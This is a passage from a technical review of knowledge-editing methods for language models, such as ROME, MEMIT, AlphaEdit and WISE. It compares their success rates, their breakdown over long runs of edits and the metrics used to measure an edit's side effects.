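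### What each scoring choice adds

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of each choice on Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) with 3,000 QAEdit questions. The next table shows their scores on the edited questions as percentages. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. WISE stores edits in a second memory beside the original weights and uses a router to choose between the two.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
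|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| No cut at the length of the correct answer | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Dropping teacher forcing lowers the scores of FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and WISE by 8 to 25 points, while letting the model decide when to stop lowers them by 18 to 37 points. The difference is larger without the added instruction, where FT-M loses nothing from dropping teacher forcing but falls from 100 to 20.2 percent when the model decides when to stop. The published abstract nevertheless calls teacher forcing the most severe fault, because it reveals both the content and the length of the right answer. That ranking is fair if the effect of revealing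 the length counts as part of teacher forcing.

An edited model may keep generating text after the answer because the edit optimizes it to produce the answer but not to stop there. Some of the extra text does harm, as when one model gave the correct date "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". But repeating Röntgen's name is untidy rather than false, and a user would still learn who won the prize. The last two rows of the table therefore give a rough range for how often the model supplies the right answer, which for ROME is 56 to 78 percent.

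An unedited model may also keep writing after it has correctly answered a question. Yang and colleagues tested only questions the model had answered wrongly before the edit, so their scores don't show how much of this problem editing causes. Asking the unedited model questions it can answer, and counting how often it repeats or contradicts itself, would provide a baseline.

GRACE fails for another reason. Its score was already down to 0.3 percent while Yang and colleagues were still cutting the output to the right length, which removes the errors after the right answer that they mainly blame for its losses. The added instruction probably moves the model's internal state too far from the stored one for the edit to apply.

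### Success rates by method

The next table compares the usual and realistic scores for single edits to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. All scores are percentages, measured on the question or prompt used for the edit.

| Method | zsRE, usual | zsRE, realistic | CounterFact, usual | CounterFact, realistic | QAEdit, usual | QAEdit, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.2 | 100.0 | 86.7 | 100.0 | 61.1 |
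| MEND | 96.7 | 28.8 | 99.7 | 47.8 | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 74.1 | 99.6 | 83.6 | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 95.0 | 68.5 | 99.7 | 79.7 | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| GRACE | 98.6 | 3.3 | 99.8 | 1.3 | 98.3 | 1.2 |
| WISE | 99.9 | 13.9 | 99.9 | 52.1 | 99.8 | 21.6 |

On QAEdit, the average for the six methods falls from 96.8 to 38.5 percent, the two figures given in the abstract. Both averages come from the same edits to the same model, so harder questions can't explain the gap. Results also differ widely between methods. Without GRACE and WISE, the lower average would be 52 percent, and ROME reached 69.1 percent on QAEdit with Llama-3.

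FT-M does about as well as ROME here, and it also did well when Ma and colleagues put long passages before the question. But its specificity is much worse. After single CounterFact edits to Llama-3, FT-M left 13.8 percent of unrelated answers unchanged under realistic scoring, compared with 84.5 percent for ROME. Its apparent robustness therefore probably comes partly from edits that also affect unrelated questions.

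Edits also often fail when the prompt takes a different form. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) installed zsRE facts as answers to questions, then asked the model to complete a sentence about the same fact. About 70 percent of the successful edits failed this test. After one edit, GPT-2 XL answered the question about Martha Neumark's date of birth with "1904", but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

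### A thousand edits in a row

Someone who maintains a model would have to keep correcting it as errors are found. Yang and colleagues simulated this by making 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another and then testing the model. The table gives the percentage of new facts the model could still state and the percentage of unrelated answers that had not changed, both under realistic scoring.

| Method | Llama-2, new facts | Llama-2, unrelated answers | Llama-3, new facts | Llama-3, unrelated answers |
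|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1 | 7.2 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | | |
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 1.5 | 100.0 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 19.5 | 18.4 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

No method kept the new facts and left unrelated answers unchanged. FT-M kept the most new facts but changed nearly every unrelated answer, while GRACE preserved the unrelated answers but almost never gave the new fact. Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3 percent on new facts for all methods except FT-M, but their table shows that this average includes FT-M. Without it, the average is about 3 percent.

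Realistic scoring explains only part of the failure. Even with teacher forcing and answers cut to the correct length, ROME scored 11.4 percent on Llama-2 and MEMIT scored 5.7 percent.

MEMIT had successfully edited 10,000 facts in GPT-J, but in a single batch. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT worked best on Llama-3 when it made all the edits at once, and that its score fell sharply with smaller batches. When they made 100 edits in five batches of 20, later batches erased much of the first, and new edits became less effective. The number of edits is therefore hard to interpret without the number of separate changes to the weights.

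### Damage to general abilities

Yao and colleagues' PIQA test had shown that repeated edits can damage other abilities, and two studies from 2024 measured this damage on more tasks. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested KN, MEND, ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 and Llama-2. Their eight tasks included arithmetic, summarization, dialogue and sentiment analysis. Performance generally fell as they added edits, whether one at a time or in larger batches. A single KN edit brought the scores on all eight tasks close to zero.

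*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports scores at each step. The table shows the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Before editing, Llama-2 scored 45.9 percent and Mistral scored 62.3 percent.

| Model and method | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, ROME | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | | |
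| MEMIT | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| MEND | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| Mistral, ROME | 61.5 | 38.6 | 0 | | |
| MEMIT | 62.5 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing on MMLU gives about 25 percent, so a score of zero means the model no longer produces usable answers. Li, Liu and colleagues found that after 10,000 edits the model produced only empty strings or random characters, which they call the muting effect.

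Before that point, a model can still write fluent English while reasoning badly. In one arithmetic problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30 percent fewer in the third than in the second. The correct total is 366. Llama-2 answered 9 after 50 edits with ROME and 306 after 50 edits with MEMIT.

The good results for PMET and MEND on Llama-2 are less reassuring than they look, because the table doesn't show whether the new facts survived. In the study by Yang and colleagues, neither the new facts nor the unrelated answers stayed intact after 1,000 MEND edits to the chat version of Llama-2. For GRACE, Li, Liu and colleagues report scores of zero on every task after 100 edits, while Yang and colleagues found all unrelated answers unchanged after 1,000. GRACE doesn't change the original weights, so the zero scores suggest a problem with its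 settings or code.

Using a larger model gives limited protection against the side effects of editing. Li, Liu and colleagues tested Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the larger ones lost their abilities more slowly after ROME edits. With MEMIT, the rate of decline didn't seem to depend on size.

They also conclude that models trained to follow instructions decline more slowly, but the evidence for this is weak. On Mistral, 100 MEMIT edits reduced the instruction-trained version to zero on MMLU, while the base version still scored 24.6 percent. Their ROME results for the chat version of Llama-2 nearly duplicate those for the base model. The unedited models scored 20.3 and 14.4 percent on arithmetic, yet after one edit both scored 15.3 percent. Some of the "chat" scores may therefore have come from the base model.

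Li, Liu and colleagues tested safety with TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model chooses true statements over common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which measures whether it recognizes hateful statements. Scores fell after a few dozen edits, even in models with safety training. Many then rose again at 100 edits, when the models were badly damaged. The researchers attribute this rise to the disruption itself. Higher scores on these tests therefore don't necessarily mean safer behavior, and neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

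### Gradual loss and sudden collapse

Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on long runs of CounterFact edits made one at a time. With ROME, new edits almost always succeeded at first, but the neighborhood score fell steadily and the model slowly forgot earlier edits. Between 100 and 1,000 edits in, a single edit made the model forget nearly everything and fail at every task. With MEMIT, GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits and forgot about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME.

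Gupta and colleagues found that the "disabling edits" that triggered ROME's collapse ruined the model even when made first, on an unedited model. These edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. With MEMIT, the edit that ended a run did no such damage when made first. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) also found that a single ROME edit from CounterFact could cause collapse in each of three models. It defined collapse as a perplexity above 1,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

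At least some of these single-edit collapses seem to come from a fault in ROME's code. Yang and colleagues replaced ROME with a corrected version, R-ROME, because the original code handled keys inconsistently. They cite *Rebuilding ROME* and *The Fall of ROME*, two 2024 papers on the collapse of edited models, for this.

The ROME formula shows how inconsistent keys could do so much damage. It divides the weight change by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, which is always positive if both copies of k* are the same. In the invented Louvre example, this divisor was 2. If the code paired C⁻¹k* = (0.5, 1) with a slightly different key, (2, −0.9), the divisor would be 0.1 and the weight change would be roughly 20 times too large.

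The correction doesn't make ROME suitable for long runs of edits. R-ROME, the corrected version, had scores of 0.1 percent after 1,000 edits in the study by Yang and colleagues. The coding fault may therefore explain why one edit can disable a model, but damage from many ordinary edits needs another explanation.

### Why damage builds up

Each edit adds its own disturbance to unrelated inputs. After n ROME edits in the same layer, the total change in the module's output for a key k is

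Wₙk − W₀k = Σᵢ aᵢ(k) · dᵢ

where aᵢ(k) is the factor for edit i and dᵢ is the full push of that edit. Suppose an unrelated key has a factor of only 0.02 for every edit, and the pushes are equally strong. If they point in unrelated directions, 1,000 edits add up to about √1000 × 0.02, or 0.6 of a full push. If they all point the same way, they add up to 20 full pushes.

A later edit can also overwrite facts added by earlier edits. ROME estimates C on the unedited model, so C doesn't include the keys of those facts, and overwriting the facts incurs no penalty.

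Gupta and colleagues attribute the gradual loss to the edited layer drifting further from its original weights. On their account, the other layers were trained with the old outputs and work less and less well with the new ones. Gu, Xu and colleagues measured the same drift for ROME on GPT-2 XL. The share of entries in the edited matrix that had changed by more than 7.7 percent of their original value was 20 percent after one edit and 72.8 percent after 15.

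MEMIT may have an additional problem because it edits several layers. Changing an early layer changes the input to later layers, which alters the keys that previous edits to those layers depend on. This can't happen when ROME edits a single layer, because the layers before it, which compute the keys, don't change.

One response is to make each update smaller. RECT, from Gu, Xu and colleagues, keeps the 40 percent of the update's entries that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. It kept more than 94 percent of the editing performance and preserved more of the model's ability in most tasks, including summarization and question answering. It helped less with sentiment analysis, and they left its effect in longer runs to future work.

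### AlphaEdit's null-space projection

The method from *AlphaEdit* (2024) instead restricts the direction of each update. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) describe the calculation and repeat the original tests in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. AlphaEdit starts with a matrix K₀ of keys for facts it should preserve and finds the directions orthogonal to all these keys, which form the null space of K₀K₀ᵀ. A matrix P projects any key onto this null space, so Pk = 0 for a preserved key k.

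AlphaEdit allows only weight changes of the form ΔP, so for every preserved key

(W + ΔP)k = Wk + ΔPk = Wk

Within this limit, it chooses Δ to minimize

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term installs the new facts, the second protects the earlier edits that ROME ignores, and the third keeps the change small. For a single first edit, the solution gives an unrelated key the factor

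a(k) = (k*)ᵀPk / (λ + (k*)ᵀPk*)

This is zero for every preserved key, however strong the push.

AlphaEdit cannot edit at all if no direction is free, as in the invented Louvre example, where C has no zeros on its diagonal. Real keys have thousands of coordinates, and AlphaEdit treats a direction as free if the preserved keys have almost no component along it. An edit can therefore still slightly change the outputs for those keys, and there is no guarantee for facts missing from K₀. The free directions can also run out, because with m of them, at most m new facts with independent keys can receive arbitrary values without interfering with one another.

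Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores closely. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, its efficacy was 99.3 percent on Llama-3 and 99.8 percent on GPT-J, although the neighborhood score on Llama-3 fell by about 20 points. They made the edits in batches of 100, so they updated each model's weights only 20 times. The 1,000 separate updates in the study by Yang and colleagues were a harder test in that respect.

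An attempt to reproduce the original results for generated text failed, partly because of a likely fault in the code that generates the text. Replacing that code improved the unedited model's text, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. Editing may have damaged their writing, or another fault may remain. In the study by Gu, Huang and colleagues, Llama-3 could still write most of the new answers after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, so its output can't have been entirely incoherent then.

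The method also doesn't work on every model. Efficacy was 99.8 percent on Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, but only 45.3 percent on Gemma 2 with 2 billion. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that an extra normalization step in Gemma 2 distorts the push by rescaling the output of the feed-forward module. Phi-3 also appeared to fail, with an efficacy of 48.9 percent. But its scores were close to 50 percent on every measure even before editing, so the test may not have measured that model's probabilities properly.

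Among later methods, LangEdit also uses null-space constraints, while RLEdit and UltraEdit take other approaches. Both RLEdit and UltraEdit did worse than AlphaEdit in the comparison by Gu, Huang and colleagues.

### Up to 10,000 edits

*AlphaEdit* tested runs of up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan extended them to 10,000 in June 2026. The table gives their CounterFact scores, in percent.

| Model | Efficacy, 2,000 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | Neighborhood score, unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
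|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 | 46.7 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3 (8 billion) | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 | 89.5 | 69.0 | 49.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 78.1 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 | 83.4 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 62.2 |

After 5,000 edits, all four models score about 50 percent, no better than chance, yet GPT-J scores 97.8 percent after 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions may have run out at around 5,000 edits, but that would not explain GPT-J's recovery, because further edits would not free any up again. They leave open whether the recovery is real or an error in the evaluation. An evaluation error at 5,000 edits seems more likely, since GPT-J declined only gradually on general tasks.

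On those tasks, Llama-3's scores held up until roughly 5,000 edits and then fell. By 10,000 edits, its F1 score had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The smaller Llama-3.2 failed on BoolQ after only a few thousand edits. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL were more stable, but they started out weaker on several of the tasks, so their scores had less room to fall.

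With AlphaEdit, a model therefore remains useful after a few thousand edits, rather than only dozens or hundreds. For Llama-3, 3,000 edits appear safe for performance on general tasks and 5,000 is about the limit, at least when the edits are made in batches.

Refusals followed the same pattern. XSTest mixes harmful requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Llama-3 started with the best score and kept it until about 5,000 edits, then dropped to the level of the other three models. Two of those models' scores had barely changed since the first few thousand edits. A model that treated every request alike would get a nearly constant score, so Llama-3 may have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The combined score doesn't show whether it began to answer everything, refuse everything or write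 nonsense.

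## Do specificity scores measure specificity?

Most specificity scores, including the neighborhood scores that Suresh and Hariharan tracked through 10,000 edits, compare an edited model's predictions with reference answers from a dataset. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that such scores miss much of what an edit changes, and that testers should instead compare the edited model with the model before the edit.

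The three scores examined are exact match, token accuracy, and the neighborhood score from CounterFact. Exact match counts a question as passed only if the model produces the whole reference answer, token for token. Token accuracy, the usual score on zsRE, is the share of the reference answer's tokens that the model predicts under teacher forcing.

### Three charges against reference answers

The first criticism is that the unedited model's answer may already be wrong. For example, one zsRE question asks who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*, and the reference answer is Hugo Weaving. If the unedited model names another actor, it has no right answer to lose, and the score stays the same if an edit replaces that wrong answer with another.

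The second is that several wordings can be right. A model that answers "MIT" fails an exact match with "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

The third criticism is that the scores can reward fluency. The first tokens of an answer can make the rest easy to predict whatever the question was, as in the earlier "New York City" example. The later tokens can raise the score even if the model can no longer produce the answer from the question alone. This affects token accuracy and, when answers have several tokens, the neighborhood score.

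Liu and colleagues add that all these scores reduce a gradual change to a pass or a fail. Exact match is so strict that nearly every method fails it, while a model can change a great deal and still pass on the neighborhood score.

### What the unedited model answers

To see how often these problems occur, Liu and colleagues asked the unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model 2,000 specificity questions from each dataset. A second model, GPT-5 nano, judged whether each response agreed with the reference answer. The researchers then scored the two groups of questions separately. All figures are percentages.

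| Questions | Share of sample | Exact match | Token accuracy | Neighborhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, response agrees with reference | 33 | 0.5 | 40.6 | |
| zsRE, response disagrees | 67 | 0.0 | 37.6 | |
| CounterFact, response agrees | 51 | 35.7 | | 97.6 |
| CounterFact, response disagrees | 49 | 0.0 | | 81.2 |

The zsRE result casts the most doubt on specificity scores. Llama-3 agreed with the reference on only a third of the questions, and its token accuracy was 3 points higher on those than on the rest. Because token accuracy barely depends on whether the model knows the answer, it can't measure well whether an edit destroyed that knowledge.

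The exact-match score of 0.5 percent on questions that the model answers correctly is probably due more to format than to synonyms like "MIT". A chat model tends to reply in a sentence, but exact match requires the name to follow the question immediately.

The 81.2 percent on CounterFact is weaker evidence of a fluency effect. A model can pass the neighborhood test without knowing the right answer, as the Turkish Red Crescent example showed, but some of these passes probably reflect partial knowledge. Comparing the true and false objects after an unrelated question would show how much of the score comes from the words alone.

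Researchers can avoid some of the damage within the old approach. Most papers report the unedited model's score, which gives readers the right baseline. Cohen and colleagues went further in RippleEdits by dropping every question the unedited model got wrong. Neither step solves the problems of wording and fluency.

### Comparing the model with itself

The alternative needs no reference answers. It gives the same unrelated question to the model before and after the edit and compares the two predictions for the next token. The first measure is the KL divergence between the two, which CounterFact+ already included and which Liu and colleagues don't claim as new. Their second measure is easier to read. Let Sₖ be the set of the k most probable next tokens before the edit and Sₖ* the same set afterwards. Then

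overlap at k = |Sₖ ∩ Sₖ*| / k

Suppose the prompt is "The Musée d'Orsay is in" and the models rank these tokens highest (the example is invented):

| Rank | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | the |
| 2 | the | Paris |
| 3 | France | Rome |
| 4 | a | a |
| 5 | central | Italy |

The overlap is 0 at k = 1 because the top token changed. At k = 3 the lists share "Paris" and "the", so the overlap is 2/3. At k = 5 they also share "a", so the overlap is 3/5. An equivalent formula is 1 − d/(2k), where d is the number of tokens that appear in only one of the two lists. At k = 5 those tokens are "France", "central", "Rome" and "Italy", which gives 1 − 4/10 = 3/5.

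Overlap ignores the order and probabilities of the tokens within each set. Overlap at k = 1, or top-1 agreement, would therefore be perfect after both invented edits in the CounterFact+ example, because "Paris" remained the most probable token each time.

Similar all-or-nothing comparisons were already common. Yao and colleagues counted the answer to an unrelated question as preserved if it matched the unedited model's, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still defines locality by whether the original output remains the most probable. Liu and colleagues mainly add evidence that the choice of comparison changes the results.

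### Turning MEMIT's preservation weight up and down

MEMIT's objective has a weight, λ, that sets how strongly it protects other facts. With kᵢ and mᵢ as the keys and target values of the new facts, and kⱼ as keys sampled from ordinary text, MEMIT chooses the weight change Δ that minimizes

Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The second sum measures how far the edit moves the layer's output for other keys, so a larger λ should mean fewer side effects. Liu and colleagues varied λ over four orders of magnitude and installed 2,000 facts in Llama-3 in a single batch at each setting. They avoided repeated batches because each batch would have changed the keys for the next.

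| λ | CounterFact: neighborhood score | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence | zsRE: token accuracy | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 0 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1.5 × 10⁶ | 89.7 | 95.4 | 0.015 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 1.5 × 10⁵ | 89.2 | 86.5 | 0.127 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 1.5 × 10⁴ (usual) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.431 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1.5 × 10³ | 87.2 | 74.3 | 0.539 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| 1.5 × 10² | 87.1 | 74.1 | 0.552 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

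Between the strongest protection and the weakest, the neighborhood score on CounterFact falls from 89.7 to 87.1, while top-1 agreement falls from 95.4 to 74.1. At the usual setting, 2,000 edits lower the neighborhood score by only 1.6 points, but they change the most probable next token on 23 percent of the same prompts.

On zsRE, token accuracy moves the wrong way. Every edited model in the table scores higher than the unedited one.

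Liu and colleagues measure the agreement between λ's effect and each score with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Both new measures reach 1.00 on both datasets. Liu and colleagues describe the old scores as weakly correlated, which is fair for exact match on CounterFact (0.20) but not for the neighborhood score (0.87), which misplaces only the unedited model. So on Llama-3, the neighborhood score ranks the settings in nearly the right order, but its values span a very narrow range.

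The neighborhood score's narrow range is partly specific to Llama-3. On Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the score falls from 85.5 to 68.5 over the same settings and follows λ perfectly. On GPT-2 XL, it falls from 77.8 to 68.4. Top-1 agreement still changes more, by about 38 points on each model, but the 17-point drop in neighborhood score on Qwen2.5 is too large to overlook.

The sweep also leaves out efficacy. Very strong protection can preserve a model's predictions simply because many of the edits fail.

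### Ranking the editing methods

Liu and colleagues compared ten editing methods on Llama-3. The table leaves out NAMET and PRUNE, two variants whose CounterFact results are almost identical to MEMIT's. AdaEdit is another locate-then-edit method. All columns except KL divergence are percentages.

| Method | CounterFact: efficacy | Neighborhood score | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence | zsRE: token accuracy | Top-1 agreement |
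|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 | 0 | 38.6 | 100 |
| RECT | 96.8 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 0.42 | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.43 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| EMMET | 99.8 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 | 0.63 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 84.1 | 62.4 | 1.09 | 48.0 | 13.8 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 61.2 | 1.15 | 47.8 | 13.1 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 | 0.09 | 39.3 | 53.1 |
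| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 2.6 | 5.62 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ by only half a point on the neighborhood score (87.7 against 87.2) but by more than five points on top-1 agreement (76.8 against 71.2). If each score came from 2,000 independent prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point for the old neighborhood score and 1.4 points for the new top-1 agreement score. Only the new score could then separate the two methods. Liu and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's larger disturbance to its null-space projection, which protects existing facts only approximately.

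Another group, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), used the same measures on Llama-3 in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They report a CounterFact top-1 agreement of 77.4 percent for MEMIT and 71.4 percent for AlphaEdit. They sampled only 200 edit requests per dataset, so the close match to the earlier figures is partly luck, but the gap between the two methods is similar.

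The case for replacing the neighborhood score on CounterFact is weaker than it first looks. Excluding WISE, the neighborhood score and top-1 agreement never rank two methods in opposite orders. Apart from near ties, both identify the same locate-then-edit method as disturbing Llama-3 least. For these methods, the neighborhood score is misleading only about the size of the disturbance.

On zsRE, token accuracy and top-1 agreement give conflicting results. AdaEdit and PMET have the highest token accuracy, almost 10 points above the unedited model, but nearly the lowest top-1 agreement.

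Liu and colleagues also argue that a good score should rank methods similarly on both datasets. On Llama-3, Kendall's τ between the CounterFact and zsRE rankings is 0.97 for top-1 agreement, 0.28 for exact match, and −0.09 for the other old scores. The −0.09 doesn't measure the stability of any one score, because it compares the neighborhood score on CounterFact with token accuracy on zsRE. It also counts the unedited model as a method. Without the unedited model, the published scores give a τ of about 0.07, which is still no agreement.

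The new measures are less stable on other models. For top-1 agreement, τ is 0.73 on Qwen2.5 and 0.47 on GPT-2 XL. Some instability is reasonable because CounterFact's prompts concern close neighbors of the edited fact and zsRE's concern random facts, and a method could protect one group of facts better than the other.

### One token position

Both new measures use only the prediction that follows the last token of the question. This avoids the fluency problem, because the tester supplies no part of the answer, but the measures leave out everything the model would write after the first token. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider it acceptable for the sake of a simple test.

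This limit may matter for WISE. Its top-1 agreement on CounterFact is 97.7 percent, the best of the ten methods, but its neighborhood score is 6 points below the unedited model's, a bigger loss than AlphaEdit's. This may be because WISE's router leaves most questions to the original weights but switches to the second memory once part of an answer is in the text. The neighborhood score covers all the tokens of both candidate answers, so it could detect such a switch when the new measures could not.

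Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) provide more direct evidence in *KLOD*. They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 and measured the KL divergence between each edited model and the original on unrelated facts, both at positions inside the prompt and at the positions that predict the answer. LocFT-BF fine-tunes part of one layer on all the facts over several passes, and KLOD adds penalties that keep the other predictions close to the original model's.

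| Method | KL inside the prompt | KL at answer positions | Unrelated predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 3.54 | 4.81 | 15.8% |
| LocFT-BF | 2.48 | 10.14 | 1.9% |
| KLOD | 0.14 | 1.13 | 44.8% |

AlphaEdit disturbs the model more than LocFT-BF does inside the prompt, but LocFT-BF disturbs it twice as much as AlphaEdit at the answer positions. The share of unchanged predictions also indicates more disturbance from LocFT-BF there. A divergence measured at one place therefore can't represent the whole text. These results don't show that Liu and colleagues chose the wrong position, because they use the first answer position.

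### When a change does no harm

The perfect correlation with λ confirms that KL divergence and top-k overlap are sensitive to changes in the model's final output, which there was little reason to doubt. MEMIT's second term penalizes changes in the edited layer's output, and when that output changes less, the final output usually changes less too. Using the regularizer as the standard can't show whether these changes matter to someone using the model. Liu and colleagues concede that the strength of the regularizer doesn't fully determine specificity.

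*Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a 2024 paper on model compression, separates capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, such as KL divergence or the number of answers that change. The old specificity scores are closer to capability metrics, while the new ones are distance metrics. A distance metric does not distinguish between a corrected answer, a newly wrong answer and a harmless change of wording.

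The zsRE results probably contain many harmless changes. After MEMIT edits at the usual setting, top-1 agreement on Llama-3 fell to 43.6 percent, but exact match rose from 0.2 to 5.2 percent, and to 10.0 percent with AdaEdit. The 2,000 edits were about other subjects, so they probably didn't teach the model these answers, but they do train it to put a short answer directly after a question. If its answer used to begin with "The" and now begins with "Hugo", the first token has changed but the model hasn't lost a fact. We don't know how much of the drop this explains, and a change of style across all questions may itself be unwelcome. But we can't read 43.6 percent agreement as a loss of more than half of the model's unrelated knowledge.

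A better test would have both models write complete answers and a judge decide whether the two mean the same thing. This would allow for different wordings, require no reference answer and cover the whole response. Liu and colleagues used a language model as a judge to sort the unedited model's answers, and Yang and colleagues used one to score edits. The test would take more computation, and the judge's errors would add noise. It would also miss small shifts in probability, so KL divergence would still be needed.

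Another problem with KL divergence is that its values are risky to compare across models or datasets, though they are useful for comparing methods on one model and one dataset. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models and counted how often the most probable token changed. For small disturbances, that rate grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, but the multiplier differed by a factor of four across models and types of text. MEMIT's results show a similar discrepancy. The top token changed in 23 percent of cases on CounterFact, where the divergence was 0.43, and in 54 percent on zsRE, where it was 0.59.

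Felicio recommends total variation instead, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the unedited model's probabilities, P, and the edited model's, P*:

TV = ½ Σ |P(w) − P*(w)|

In the compressed models, the rate of changed top tokens was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The two invented edits that raised "Rome" and "Vatican" by 0.2 each have the same total variation, 0.2, although their KL divergences were 0.13 and 0.32. The ratio may not hold for edited models, which Felicio didn't test and whose changes are more targeted than those from compression.

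### EVK-Bench: noise instead of new questions

Comparing a model with itself removes the need for reference answers, but the tester still needs questions, and a dataset contains only so many. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, generate more inputs by adding random noise to existing ones. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, is named after "embedding-virtualized knowledge". An embedding is the vector that represents a token when it enters the model. The test works as follows:

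1. Take the prompt for an edited fact from CounterFact and look up its embeddings.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the tokens of the subject, to those of the relation, or to all of them.
3. Give the same noisy input to the model before and after editing, and take the internal state at the last token from each.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two states, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call embedding stability.

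There are three noisy versions of each of the 2,000 prompts, 6,000 in total. A second score, text stability, is the same cosine measured on 5,000 ordinary text prompts from CounterFact that have no fixed answer. Despite its name, it compares the models' internal states, not the text they write. The next table shows results after 1,000 edits, made in batches of 100. Both stability scores are cosines multiplied by 100.

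| Model and method | CounterFact neighborhood score | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, MEMIT | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| EVK-Edit | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 70.8 | 83.7 | 75.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.6 | 87.1 | 83.4 |
| EVK-Edit | 80.5 | 88.2 | 83.8 |

On Llama-3, AlphaEdit's neighborhood score is 7 points higher than MEMIT's, but this lead disappears under noise, while on GPT-J it remains. AlphaEdit may therefore protect less of Llama-3's knowledge than results on the CounterFact prompts suggest.

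The neighborhood scores also qualify the earlier comparison, in which MEMIT disturbed Llama-3 less than AlphaEdit did. That comparison used edits applied in a single batch, while the neighborhood scores come from edits applied in ten batches. AlphaEdit protects earlier edits and was designed for repeated updates, so which method does less harm may depend on the number of updates.

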